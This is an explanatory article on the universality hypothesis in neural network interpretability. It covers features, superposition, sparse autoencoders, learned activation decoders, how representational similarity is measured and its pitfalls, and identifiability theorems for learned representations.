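# The universality hypothesis for neural networks and the extraction of human-understandable concepts

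## Background on networks, concepts and decoders

The universality hypothesis is the claim that different neural networks trained separately come to represent the same things internally, even though their weights differ. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure starts the weights at random values, runs the program on many examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the program's errors. Two training runs with different random starting values end with different weights, even if the examples and the layout of the program are identical.

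It matters most to people who work on interpretability, the study of what networks compute and how. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can record every weight and every intermediate value in a network, so networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden. The hard part is working out what the numbers mean in terms a person can follow.

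### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network computes in layers. In a network that labels photographs, the first layer receives the pixel values, does some arithmetic on them and passes a list of numbers to the second layer. Each later layer does the same with the list it receives, until the last layer produces a score for each possible label. The list of numbers that one layer produces for one photograph is called an activation.

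Each position in the list belongs to one neuron. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative (a step called ReLU). When the resulting number is large, researchers say the neuron fires.

A list of 500 numbers is also a point in a space of 500 dimensions. A layer's representation is the way its activations for many inputs are arranged in this space. The activations for photographs of dogs might be close together and far from those for photographs of trucks. A direction in the space is a weighted combination of neurons, and the simplest direction puts all the weight on a single neuron.

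### Features and circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company OpenAI, examines the image network InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. It describes a family of neurons in one early layer that fire at curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to curves in one orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations.

The team gave seven arguments for calling these neurons curve detectors. When they adjusted an image to make a neuron fire strongly, the image filled with curves. The neurons fired for artificial curves only near the expected orientation, and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When the team rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped firing and the next in the family started. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, following the rule they thought the neurons implemented,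 and it behaved much like the original. This is careful work by the standards of the field, though the team acknowledged that the neurons could still have a rare second trigger.

Curvature is here a feature, meaning a property of the input that a network encodes, usually as a direction in activation space. A concept is a category or property that a person could name and apply. In this case the two match. They do not always. The same layers of InceptionV1 contain "high-low frequency detectors", which fire where there is fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. This seems to help locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. The team had not anticipated such a feature, though it made sense once they saw it. (Some researchers use "concept" more widely. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, include units of information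 that have no natural human description.)

A circuit is a set of features or components, and the weighted connections between them, that carry out a computation. For example, curve detectors get their input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights between a simple detector and a full curve detector form a five-by-five grid in which the positive weights trace a curve. So the full detector fires when short pieces of curve line up along the right path, and negative weights suppress it when the pieces have the opposite orientation.

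Olah and colleagues traced a larger circuit, which detects dog heads, through four layers. It has one pathway for heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons combine them to respond to a dog's head facing either way.

### Superposition

Many neurons respond to several things with no apparent common theme. One in InceptionV1 fires at cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits hard to interpret because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that single connection stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

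Olah and colleagues found a clue to the cause in InceptionV1, where one neuron in a middle layer detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This arrangement, which they named superposition, saves neurons and works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, defines superposition more generally as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The paper studies small artificial networks, including one that has to fit five features into two dimensions.

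For example, the five features can each have their own direction in a plane, spaced evenly 72 degrees apart. A feature's reading is how far the activation extends along its direction. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1. Its two neighbours have readings of 0.31 although they are absent, and the other two have readings of −0.81. A neuron that subtracts 0.31 from a reading and sets negative results to zero removes the false readings and keeps the true one.

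Suppose features one and three occur together. Their readings are only 0.19 each, while the reading for feature two, which lies between them and is absent, is 0.62. After the subtraction, only feature two remains.

Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each input contains only a few of the features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, notes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Larger spaces also have far more room than a plane does. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

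Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Barez and colleagues caution that neurons can become polysemantic for other reasons, and that some features are not directions. But few researchers now expect to find one concept per neuron, and most of the field's tools work on directions.

### Probes, dictionaries and decoders

The simplest of these tools is the linear probe. A researcher collects a layer's activations for photographs labeled "dog" or "no dog", then fits a vector of weights *w*, one per neuron, and a constant *b*, so that *w·h + b* is positive when the activation *h* comes from a dog photograph and negative otherwise. If this works on new photographs, the layer contains information about dogs. The probe alone doesn't show whether the network uses that information. To find out, the researcher has to alter the activation along the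 direction *w* and see if the output changes. A probe is also limited to concepts that someone has labeled.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction and nearly all the *z*'s are zero. Training looks for a dictionary, and a rule for choosing the *z*'s, that make the following quantity small on average:

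‖*h* − Σ*zᵢdᵢ*‖² + λ Σ|*zᵢ*|

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activation. The second penalizes using many entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The dictionary normally has several times more entries than the layer has neurons, which leaves room for features in superposition. The resulting directions have no names, so someone still has to look at the inputs that activate, for example, entry 4,071 and decide that it means "dog".

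Learned decoders skip that step. They are models trained to turn another network's activations into statements people can read. Existing decoders work on language models, which process text in small pieces called tokens and compute an activation for each token at each layer.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build their decoder from the language model they want to study. The user writes a question, such as whether a text's sentiment is positive, and puts placeholder tokens in front of it. The software then rescales the recorded activations and adds them to the decoder's own activations at those placeholders, and the decoder answers in ordinary language. It learns to do this from about a million training examples, which include questions about the instructions a model received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the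 passage that produced the activations. Each example has a known answer, taken from the text or from existing labels, to compare with the decoder's.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses no such answers. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy has to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training improves both copies together, using a score that rises as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original.

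### Where the universality hypothesis came from

Before most of these tools existed, Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked in *Convergent Learning* (2015) whether networks with different random starting points learn the same features or "radically different sets of features that happen to perform similarly".

*Zoom In* proposed universality as the last of three claims. The first two were that features are the fundamental units of networks and that weights connect them into circuits. The third was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The paper labelled all three claims speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. The paper defended making a strong statement despite the risk of being wrong.

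Olah and colleagues had much less evidence for universality than for their claims about curve detectors in InceptionV1. Researchers already widely accepted that the first layer of an image network learns Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges at particular angles. In later layers, Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four different networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen similar low-level features in networks trained on photographs from Places365 instead of the usual ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal". It covers only simple visual features, which almost any system that processes photographs might need, and they made no such comparison for dog-head detectors.

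They also described what better evidence would look like. Earlier studies had found neurons in different networks whose firing was highly correlated, but neurons can be correlated even when they detect different features. For example, a detector for fur texture in one network and a detector for dog bodies in another would fire at mostly the same photographs, though a fur coat would activate only the first. A proper test would first characterise a feature in detail, then show that the same feature forms in many networks, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours. The team had not done this, and left open whether their low-level examples were typical.

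Two related hypotheses are broader. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of learner arrive at roughly the concepts people use, such as "tree", because those concepts summarise the information about a thing that matters at a distance from it. John Wentworth put forward an early form of this hypothesis in *Alignment By Default* (2020). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives, including image networks and language models, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

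### Why researchers want it to be true

Universality matters partly because it would save researchers from repeating work. Olah and colleagues asked readers to imagine a world in which every species had cells with completely different parts. Biologists there would probably give up on studying cells in general and focus on a few important species. If universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it for each new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of networks that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year". They could still study circuits, but they would have to repeat much more of the work.

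How far findings about one network apply to another depends on what the networks share. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where networks converge on the same kinds of algorithm or recurring pattern but encode them differently, from strong universality, where their internal representations converge on a shared form. Detailed findings and the methods behind them may transfer readily if strong universality holds, but if only the weak version holds, even a complete account of one network might fail to generalise to the next.

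The other reason is that if networks converge on the categories people use, then human words fit what networks represent, and an explanation in English can be accurate. Wentworth hoped for more. In *Alignment By Default*, he put the chance at perhaps 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple internal encoding of human values, much as image networks have one for trees. Researchers might then locate and use that encoding. The figure is a personal guess, and he says he is unsure whether natural abstraction is the right way to think about the problem.

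Different networks can learn the same feature without that feature corresponding to a human concept. For example, high-low frequency detectors recur in all four of the networks in *Zoom In*, but they match no everyday concept.

This matters a great deal for learned decoders, whose output is always in human words. Some of a decoder's statements about what a network represents are easy to check. If the statement is that the text mentions a dog, a person can read the text. But the statements people most want from a decoder concern things that never appear in the text, such as an unspoken suspicion or plan, and there is nothing to compare those with. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's plain-language account of its decoder, acknowledges that nobody can check an explanation directly, because nobody knows what an activation actually encodes.

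A decoder can score well in training even if its output does not correctly describe the activation. When the second copy accurately rebuilds an activation from an explanation, the explanation contains information that copy can use, but the copy may not interpret the words as a human reader would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a different weakness in decoders that answer questions. Such a decoder could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text alone, and its answers would look just as good.

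Universality might help here, because a person can test a decoder on the easy cases, and if the network's concepts are also the person's concepts, success there might be a reason to trust it on the hard ones. Whether that inference works depends on what "the same concept" means. The phrase needs what Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, calls deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", as mathematicians eventually did with infinity.

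## What it would mean for two networks to have the same concept

"Different networks learn the same concepts" is an incomplete claim. To test it, a researcher first has to fill four blanks:

- **Object:** what the networks share. It could be single neurons, directions, the entries of an SAE's dictionary, the whole arrangement of a layer's activations (its geometry), circuits or algorithms.
- **Transformation:** what the researcher may do to one network before comparing it with the other, such as reordering its neurons, rotating its activation space or applying any linear map.
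- **Learners:** who is supposed to agree. The claim might cover only runs with different seeds (random starting points), or also networks with different layouts or training data, image networks and language models, or networks and people.
- **Amount:** whether they share everything, most things, or only the part that matters for some purpose.

People who seem to disagree about universality are often just using different definitions of "the same concept". *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) points out one such case. Researchers studying "Rosetta neurons" look for individual neurons in different models that activate on the same inputs, while the Platonic Representation Hypothesis concerns which inputs a model treats as similar to each other. Two networks could have the same similarities between inputs and still have no matching neurons.

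### An example with four networks

Suppose the only inputs are a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Network A has two neurons. Neuron *a* is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and neuron *b* is 1 for squares and 0 for circles. Three other networks, B, C and D, receive the same inputs and have these activations:

| | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
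| A | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1.41) | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0) |
| C | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| D | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

B's activations are A's rotated by 45 degrees. The distance between any two inputs' activations is the same as in A, and if the weights of B's next layer undo the rotation, the two networks give identical outputs. But neither of B's neurons represents "red" on its own. The first is highest for the red circle and lowest for the blue square. Across the four inputs, each neuron's correlation with "red" is only 0.71, so a search for a neuron in B that matches A's red neuron would fail.

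Whether that failure matters depends on the layer. Barez and colleagues explain that a step like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role. ReLU would turn B's −0.71 into zero and change the distances. But individual neurons have no special role in the residual stream, the running total that the layers of a language model read from and add to. A rotation there is harmless, and a neuron-by-neuron comparison can miss a perfect match.

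Network C multiplies the activation of A's colour neuron by 10. Its neurons correlate perfectly with A's, and a linear map converts either network's activations into the other's, but the geometry is different. In A, the red square is at distance 1 from both the red circle and the blue square. In C, the red square is still at distance 1 from the red circle, but it is at distance 10 from the blue square.

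Even so, every object has the same two nearest neighbours in C as in A. Matching the full geometry guarantees matching neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, corrected similarity scores between real models for chance agreement. The agreement on neighbours remained, but most of the evidence for agreement on the full geometry disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) complicates this result by pointing out that the scores that survived the correction differ from the others in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover close neighbours or the whole space.

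D has one neuron per object. A linear probe can still find "red" by adding the first two neurons, and "square" by adding the first and third. So a linear map takes D to A, but none takes A to D. In A, the activations for the red square and the blue circle add up to (1, 1), and so do those for the red circle and the blue square. Any linear map would keep these two sums equal, but in D they are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0).

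A linear probe for the odd category "red square or blue circle" works on D but fails on A, so a later layer can pick up this category much more easily from D.

| What has to match | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons, by correlation | Different | Same | Different |
| All distances between inputs | Same | Different | Different |
| Each input's two nearest neighbours | Same | Same | Different (all tied in D) |
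| Activations, after a linear map in either direction | Same | Same | Different |
| Whether a linear probe can find "red" and "square" | Same | Same | Same |

Allowing more transformations makes it easier for two networks to count as the same. If a researcher may use any one-to-one mapping, including a lookup table, then all four networks count as the same, but so do the raw pixels of the four pictures. The claim that the networks are the same then has almost no content.

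### Matching dictionaries, and matching most of a network

SAE dictionaries do not fully avoid the trouble with rotations, even though their entries are directions and not neurons, because a dictionary depends on the SAE as well as on the network. Suppose that every dictionary entry for A has length 1, as is usual. With room for two entries, the dictionary that reconstructs A exactly with the lowest sparsity penalty has one for "red" and one for "square". The red square then uses both at strength 1, for a total of 2. A third entry pointing diagonally would cover the red square alone at strength 1.41, so adding it lowers the penalty. The larger dictionary has one entry each for the red square, the red circle and the blue square (the blue circle is zero and needs none), so it looks like D's neurons although it comes from A.

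*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that researchers make with such dictionaries. Translation means that passing one network's activations through the two dictionaries produces the other network's activations. Concept consistency means that the entries match one to one, so that entry 12 in one dictionary is active on the same inputs as entry 12 in the other. The two properties would go together if each activation had only one possible breakdown into entries, but an SAE's dictionary is large enough to allow several. In the paper's experiments, neither property reliably produced the other.

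They also distinguish matching activations on each input from matching the overall clouds of activations. For example, if someone swaps A's two neurons, the cloud of four points lands exactly on itself, but the red circle is now where the blue square was, so half the inputs no longer match. On activations from real models, methods that only matched the clouds did not recover which inputs belonged together. Giving these methods the correct pairs for 1% of the data was enough to fix this.

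The amount of agreement between two networks can also mislead. In C, the colour neuron varies so much more than the shape neuron that colour accounts for 99% of the variance in the activations. A network with only the colour neuron would match C on 99% of the variance but have no concept of shape. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that two networks share a concept that accounts for little of the variance.

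### Strong and weak universality

Barez and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which networks share representations, from weak universality, in which they share algorithms or recurring patterns of computation. They consider the weak version better supported, because attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models. The evidence for the strong version comes mostly from similarity measures such as CKA, and recent studies have found those results fragile. The definitions also don't specify how much of a representation has to converge. Nor do they specify which transformations are allowed, so B might or might not have the same form as A.

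*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) had already defined strong and weak universality slightly differently. In that paper, strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

These definitions classify the same evidence differently. Curve detectors that recur in four image networks are shared features, so they are evidence for strong universality in the 2023 sense, but Barez and colleagues count them as evidence for the weak version. A statement like "weak universality holds but strong universality doesn't" can therefore mean two different things, depending on whose definitions the writer is using.

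The distinction was sharp in small networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained to predict the result of doing one rearrangement of five objects after another. The networks turned each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplied the matrices and found the answer that fit the product. Six families of matrices work for this, apart from a trivial one. Across 50 seeds, networks most often learned two of the families, but which ones and how many varied. None learned the family with the largest matrices.

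The networks therefore shared an algorithm but differed in which features they learned, though all drew from the same short list. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that a "periodic table" of features could exist for real tasks too, even if no single network contains all of it. This kind of universality would be useful because a researcher could recognise whatever a new network had learned, even without being able to predict it beforehand.

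Changing what is compared can also reverse the conclusion about whether two networks are alike. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on the same modular addition data (adding hours on a clock, for instance) learned entirely different circuits, which looked like a counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compared the values that the neurons compute just before ReLU and found that they have an equivalent geometry and topology, meaning the same overall shape, so by this comparison the circuits are less different than they had seemed.

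*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights represented their inputs in similar ways but did not carry out similar computations on them. Their representations were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks with random weights were even more similar to each other than the trained ones were, so much of the measured similarity came from their shared design and not from anything they had learned.

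This is also why the choice of learners matters. If two seeds of one recipe agree, the cause could be the design, the data or the world that the data describes. If an image network agrees with a language model, a shared design or a shared dataset is a less likely explanation. Both still learned from material that people made. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, raise the possibility that the common structure is local to humans and their environment on Earth. (The Umwelt hypothesis similarly ties agreement between learners to how far their circumstances overlap.)

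Ramidi and Scharp separate several claims that they think Huh and colleagues conflate. The weakest is that different models share a structure. Two further claims are that the shared structure is growing and that it describes the world accurately. The claim they call Platonic is that the structure represents the fundamental nature of reality. They accept the weakest claim, reject the Platonic one and take no position on the others.

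### Whether shared structure means shared content

Two networks can match perfectly in geometry and still differ in content, which is what philosophers call the thing a state is about. Suppose another network receives four sounds and has one neuron for "loud" and one for "high-pitched". Its activations could be exactly the same as A's, even though they have nothing to do with colour or shape.

Those two networks have very different inputs, but the same thing can happen with identical inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, give the example of one system that responds only to how shiny things are and another that responds only to their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from light bulbs in both. On pictures of objects like these, the two systems would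 have nearly the same geometry.

They then built such a case by training two networks to sort photographs into ten categories. The first trained on normal photographs, and the second on copies in which a single altered pixel indicated the category. They placed the pixels so that categories close together in the first network's activations also had pixels close together in the image. The second network sorted the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance on the originals, so it had learned to use the pixel. Yet on altered photographs its geometry matched the first network's about as well as two normally trained networks match each other.

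The experiment shows that two representations can get a high similarity score even when their content is completely different. It does not show how often such coincidences happen in practice, because the team designed this one. A partial remedy is to test on inputs where the candidate features do not occur together. Similarity was low on the original photographs, which lack the pixel.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a general objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They accept that large models may come to organise information in similar ways, but they deny that this similarity alone shows what the models represent, let alone that they all represent one underlying reality.

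The philosopher Jerry Fodor discussed a puzzle known as the disjunction problem. An internal state might occur when a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse" and never be mistaken. A complete record of when the state occurs fits both readings equally well, so finding a second network with the same pattern does not help decide between them.

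Landau and Keren also present the chance similarities that Gröger and colleagues found as a practical case of this problem. The two seem to be different problems, because better statistics can remove chance similarity, but the puzzle about the horse would remain even with perfect data.

Other critics of the Platonic reading try to explain what else gives these states their content. Ramidi and Scharp note that "dragon" sits near the words for serpent and monster in both English and Portuguese models, although there are no dragons for the models to converge on. They argue that patterns in human experience caused the patterns in text and images, and that content comes from this causal history together with the structure. *Reality and Practice* similarly argues that the mathematics of the Platonic hypothesis only concerns relations, so models may be converging on how people use words and images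 rather than on an ideal object. A causal history would distinguish A from the network that processes sounds. It helps less with the dog and the horse, since both animals can cause the same state.

The best reply to the objection is about how the system uses the structure. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, grants that structural matches are easy to find, because almost any two things with enough parts match in some way. But a match can give a state its content if the system exploits it and doing so explains why the system succeeds at a task.

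Williams's example is the rat's place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for adjacent places are strongly connected. In several models of how rats plan a route, the brain uses these connections to find a short path to a goal. The path works because the connections mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings, so it makes sense to say that the cells represent places.

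Neural networks can meet this kind of condition. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, and Mallory points out in *Representation in LLMs* that they compute with the relations between activations. An older design that compresses everything into one hidden vector has no operation for this. The condition also gives the right answer for Dujmović and colleagues' second network. The position of a pixel explains that network's success, so the network's states are about the pixel, even if their geometry closely resembles that of a normal network.

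This greatly narrows the dispute. Landau and Keren themselves think that a state's content depends on what the state does within the system, and they recommend studying circuits to find out. On either view, evidence that two networks have the same concept has to cover both how later layers use a representation and how its activations are arranged.

One remaining difficulty is that many language models learn from text alone. Their activations for colour words partly match the arrangement of actual colours, but the statistics of colour words in text might match it too. If a model succeeds by using those statistics, the match between its activations and real colours could be a by-product. Williams takes seriously the possibility that such models represent the real world, but leaves the question to further evidence.

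The other difficulty is that training may not determine whether a network's concept is "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". If training includes badly lit horses and penalises the network for treating them as dogs, there is good reason to call that response a mistake. If training never includes one, both concepts explain the network's success equally well. Two networks could then match in both structure and use on everything anyone has tested, yet respond differently to the first dark photograph of a horse. A person checking a learned decoder would have the same problem, since the cases they can check may not settle which concept the network has.

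## Theorems on when training must produce the same representation

Training may not determine whether a network's concept is "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse", but researchers have proved several theorems about which other properties of a representation it does determine. Part of a model is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it up to an allowed transformation, such as a rotation. A network's representations are sometimes identifiable, but its weights are not, because swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs.

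*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. Statistical identifiability means that every training run arrives at the same representation. Structural identifiability means that every run also recovers the hidden factors that generated the data, such as the size and position of an object in a picture. Structural identifiability is harder to prove because it requires assumptions about the hidden factors.

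### Equal predictions imply a linear match

The central theorem is about networks that choose among labels in the usual way. The last layer before the output computes an activation *f*(*x*), a list of *M* numbers, for the input *x*. Each label *y* has its own list of *M* weights, *g*(*y*). The probability of the label is

*p*(*y*|*x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*′))

where the sum runs over all the labels *y*′. Most image classifiers have this form. So do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose labels are the possible next tokens.

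Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two networks of this form, *f* and *f*′, give identical probabilities and the labels are varied enough, then *f*′(*x*) = *A f*(*x*), where the invertible matrix *A* is the same for every input.

The proof is short. Pick two labels, such as "dog" and "truck", and divide one probability by the other. The sum in the denominator cancels. The ratio is the same in both networks, so taking logarithms gives

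[*g*′(dog) − *g*′(truck)]·*f*′(*x*) = [*g*(dog) − *g*(truck)]·*f*(*x*)

Do this for *M* pairs of labels, and stack the differences in square brackets as the rows of two matrices, *L*′ and *L*. The *M* equations become

*L*′*f*′(*x*) = *L f*(*x*)

If both matrices have inverses, then *f*′(*x*) = *L*′⁻¹*L f*(*x*), so *A* is *L*′⁻¹*L*. *A* depends only on the label weights, so it is the same for every input.

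The matrices have inverses only if none of the *M* differences is a weighted sum of the others, and this takes at least *M* + 1 labels. GPT-2 has more than enough labels, since it has about 50,000 tokens and its activations have roughly a thousand numbers. The image network ResNet50 has 1,000 labels when it trains on ImageNet but 2,048 numbers in its last layer, so it has too few. For such networks, a later extension guarantees a match on only part of the space.

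The theorem's main practical consequence is that any concept a linear probe can find in one network can also be found by a linear probe in the other. If *w·f*(*x*) + *b* is positive for dogs in the first network, a probe with weights (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w* and the same constant *b* gives exactly the same outputs in the second.

The theorem doesn't single out any neurons or directions. In the earlier example with coloured shapes, networks A, B and C all count as equivalent, although B's neurons mix colour with shape and C's distances are different. The theorem also doesn't name features, so the first dog probe still needs labelled photographs.

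The match also holds only for inputs on which the two networks give the same probabilities. If they give different probabilities for a dark photograph of a horse, for example, their activations for that photograph do not match under *A*.

Interpretability researchers often study layers well before the last one, which are separated from the output by nonlinear steps such as ReLU. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues proved a result for such layers. Suppose two training runs give the same outputs, and the part of the network after the layer stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + *L*. Then the two layers match except for a rotation, reflection or shift, and an error proportional to √(2*L* + *L*²). If later layers preserve distances perfectly, *L* is zero and so is the error. But the bound loosens quickly, since an *L* of just 0.1 makes the square root 0.46. The team acknowledges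 that the condition is hard to test in real networks.

### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

No two training runs give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. They measured closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions that is closely related to the loss most classifiers minimise.

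The construction is easiest to picture in a plane. Each label's weights form an arrow, and the activations for inputs with that label cluster around it. The second network has the same arrows and clusters in a shuffled order around the circle, so no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. When the arrows are short, the two networks give noticeably different probabilities to the next most likely labels. For a photograph of a truck, one gives some probability to "ship" and the other to "horse". As the arrows get longer, both networks give "truck" a probability close to 1, and the difference between their outputs shrinks towards zero even though the activations have not changed.

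In a simulation, lengthening the arrows from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the two representations, after the best linear matching, never rose above 0.001.

This is possible because the proof for identical predictions uses the ratios between the probabilities of all the labels, including the ratio of "spaceship" to "chair" for a photograph of a dog. Training does very little to correct probabilities that small.

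Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The classifiers had only two numbers in the last layer. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. This example therefore shows only that equally good networks can differ, which is less surprising than the theorem. Two dimensions also force ten clusters into a ring, while a layer with hundreds of dimensions has far more room.

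Closeness on a stricter measure, based on the log-probabilities of nearly all the labels, does guarantee similar representations. The guarantee is informative only when the distance is below 1/(2*M*), and the CIFAR-10 networks were not close enough. In small artificial tasks, wider networks came closer on this measure and had more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues likewise found that networks came closer to a linear match as they grew larger and trained on more data. So the theorem's failure for nearly equal predictions may matter less for large networks, but nobody has proved this.

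### Recovering the factors behind the data

Two networks can match linearly without either having found the real structure of the data. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved that classifiers do find it under certain assumptions. They assume that each picture comes from a list of hidden factors, which is a point on a sphere, and that no two points produce the same picture. They also assume that the points for each class cluster around a centre and that there are enough well-spread classes. The activations of a classifier with the lowest possible loss are then a linear function of the hidden factors. A network that has only learned to name objects would therefore also encode their size and position in a form that a linear probe can read.

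In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear probe recovered 99.8% of the variance in the factors. This fell to 82% with 20 factors, and to 66% when the clusters were very tight. On computer-generated pictures of shapes, linear estimates of an object's size had a correlation of 0.21 with the true size when made from the raw pixels, and 0.99 when made from a trained network's activations. Linear probes also did better than chance on most of the properties that people had annotated in ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet results are weaker evidence, because nobody knows whether the annotated properties are the factors that generated the photographs. Reizinger and colleagues also note that an object's pose does not fit the sphere their theory assumes.

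Some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proves that no method can separate the hidden factors of arbitrary data using only unlabelled examples.

For example, suppose the size and brightness of an object vary independently, each following the same bell curve. Define two new factors, (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2. These are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and they generate exactly the same pictures. A method that uses only the pictures cannot determine which pair is the real one. For other continuous distributions, a curved transformation has the same effect. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure that favours one solution, which the theorem does not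 account for.

This does not contradict the result for classifiers, which makes strong assumptions about the data and recovers the factors only up to a linear map, so it does not determine which directions correspond to size and brightness.

Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions along which the activations are independent and as far as possible from a bell curve. It avoids bell curves because a mixture of independent factors is usually more bell-shaped than the factors themselves. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues proved that ICA approximately recovers the factors, up to order and sign, from a network that reconstructs its inputs perfectly. The factors must be independent and not bell-shaped, and both the network and the process that generates the data from them must roughly preserve distances.

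### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Another way to choose directions is to assume that each input involves only a few factors. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) combines this assumption with the theorems about classifiers. If training produces a linear function of the hidden factors, and there are more factors than dimensions, then the factors are in superposition and a tool like an SAE might recover them individually. This would identify the directions that the linear theorems do not determine, provided the activations can be broken down into a few factors in only one way.

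*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes the classical condition for an activation to have only one sparse breakdown into dictionary entries. The condition uses the dictionary's "spark", which is the size of the smallest set of entries in which one entry is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2*m*, no activation has two different breakdowns into *m* or fewer entries. Subtracting one such breakdown from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2*m* entries that equals zero, which the spark rules out.

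The condition fails, for example, when two of five features in a plane are active at once. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only one active feature at a time. This is why features one and three together looked like feature two in the earlier example of superposition.

Nobody can directly check the spark of a realistic SAE's dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) used dictionaries of 4,096 entries with 40 active at a time, so a direct check would have to cover all of the roughly 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 entries.

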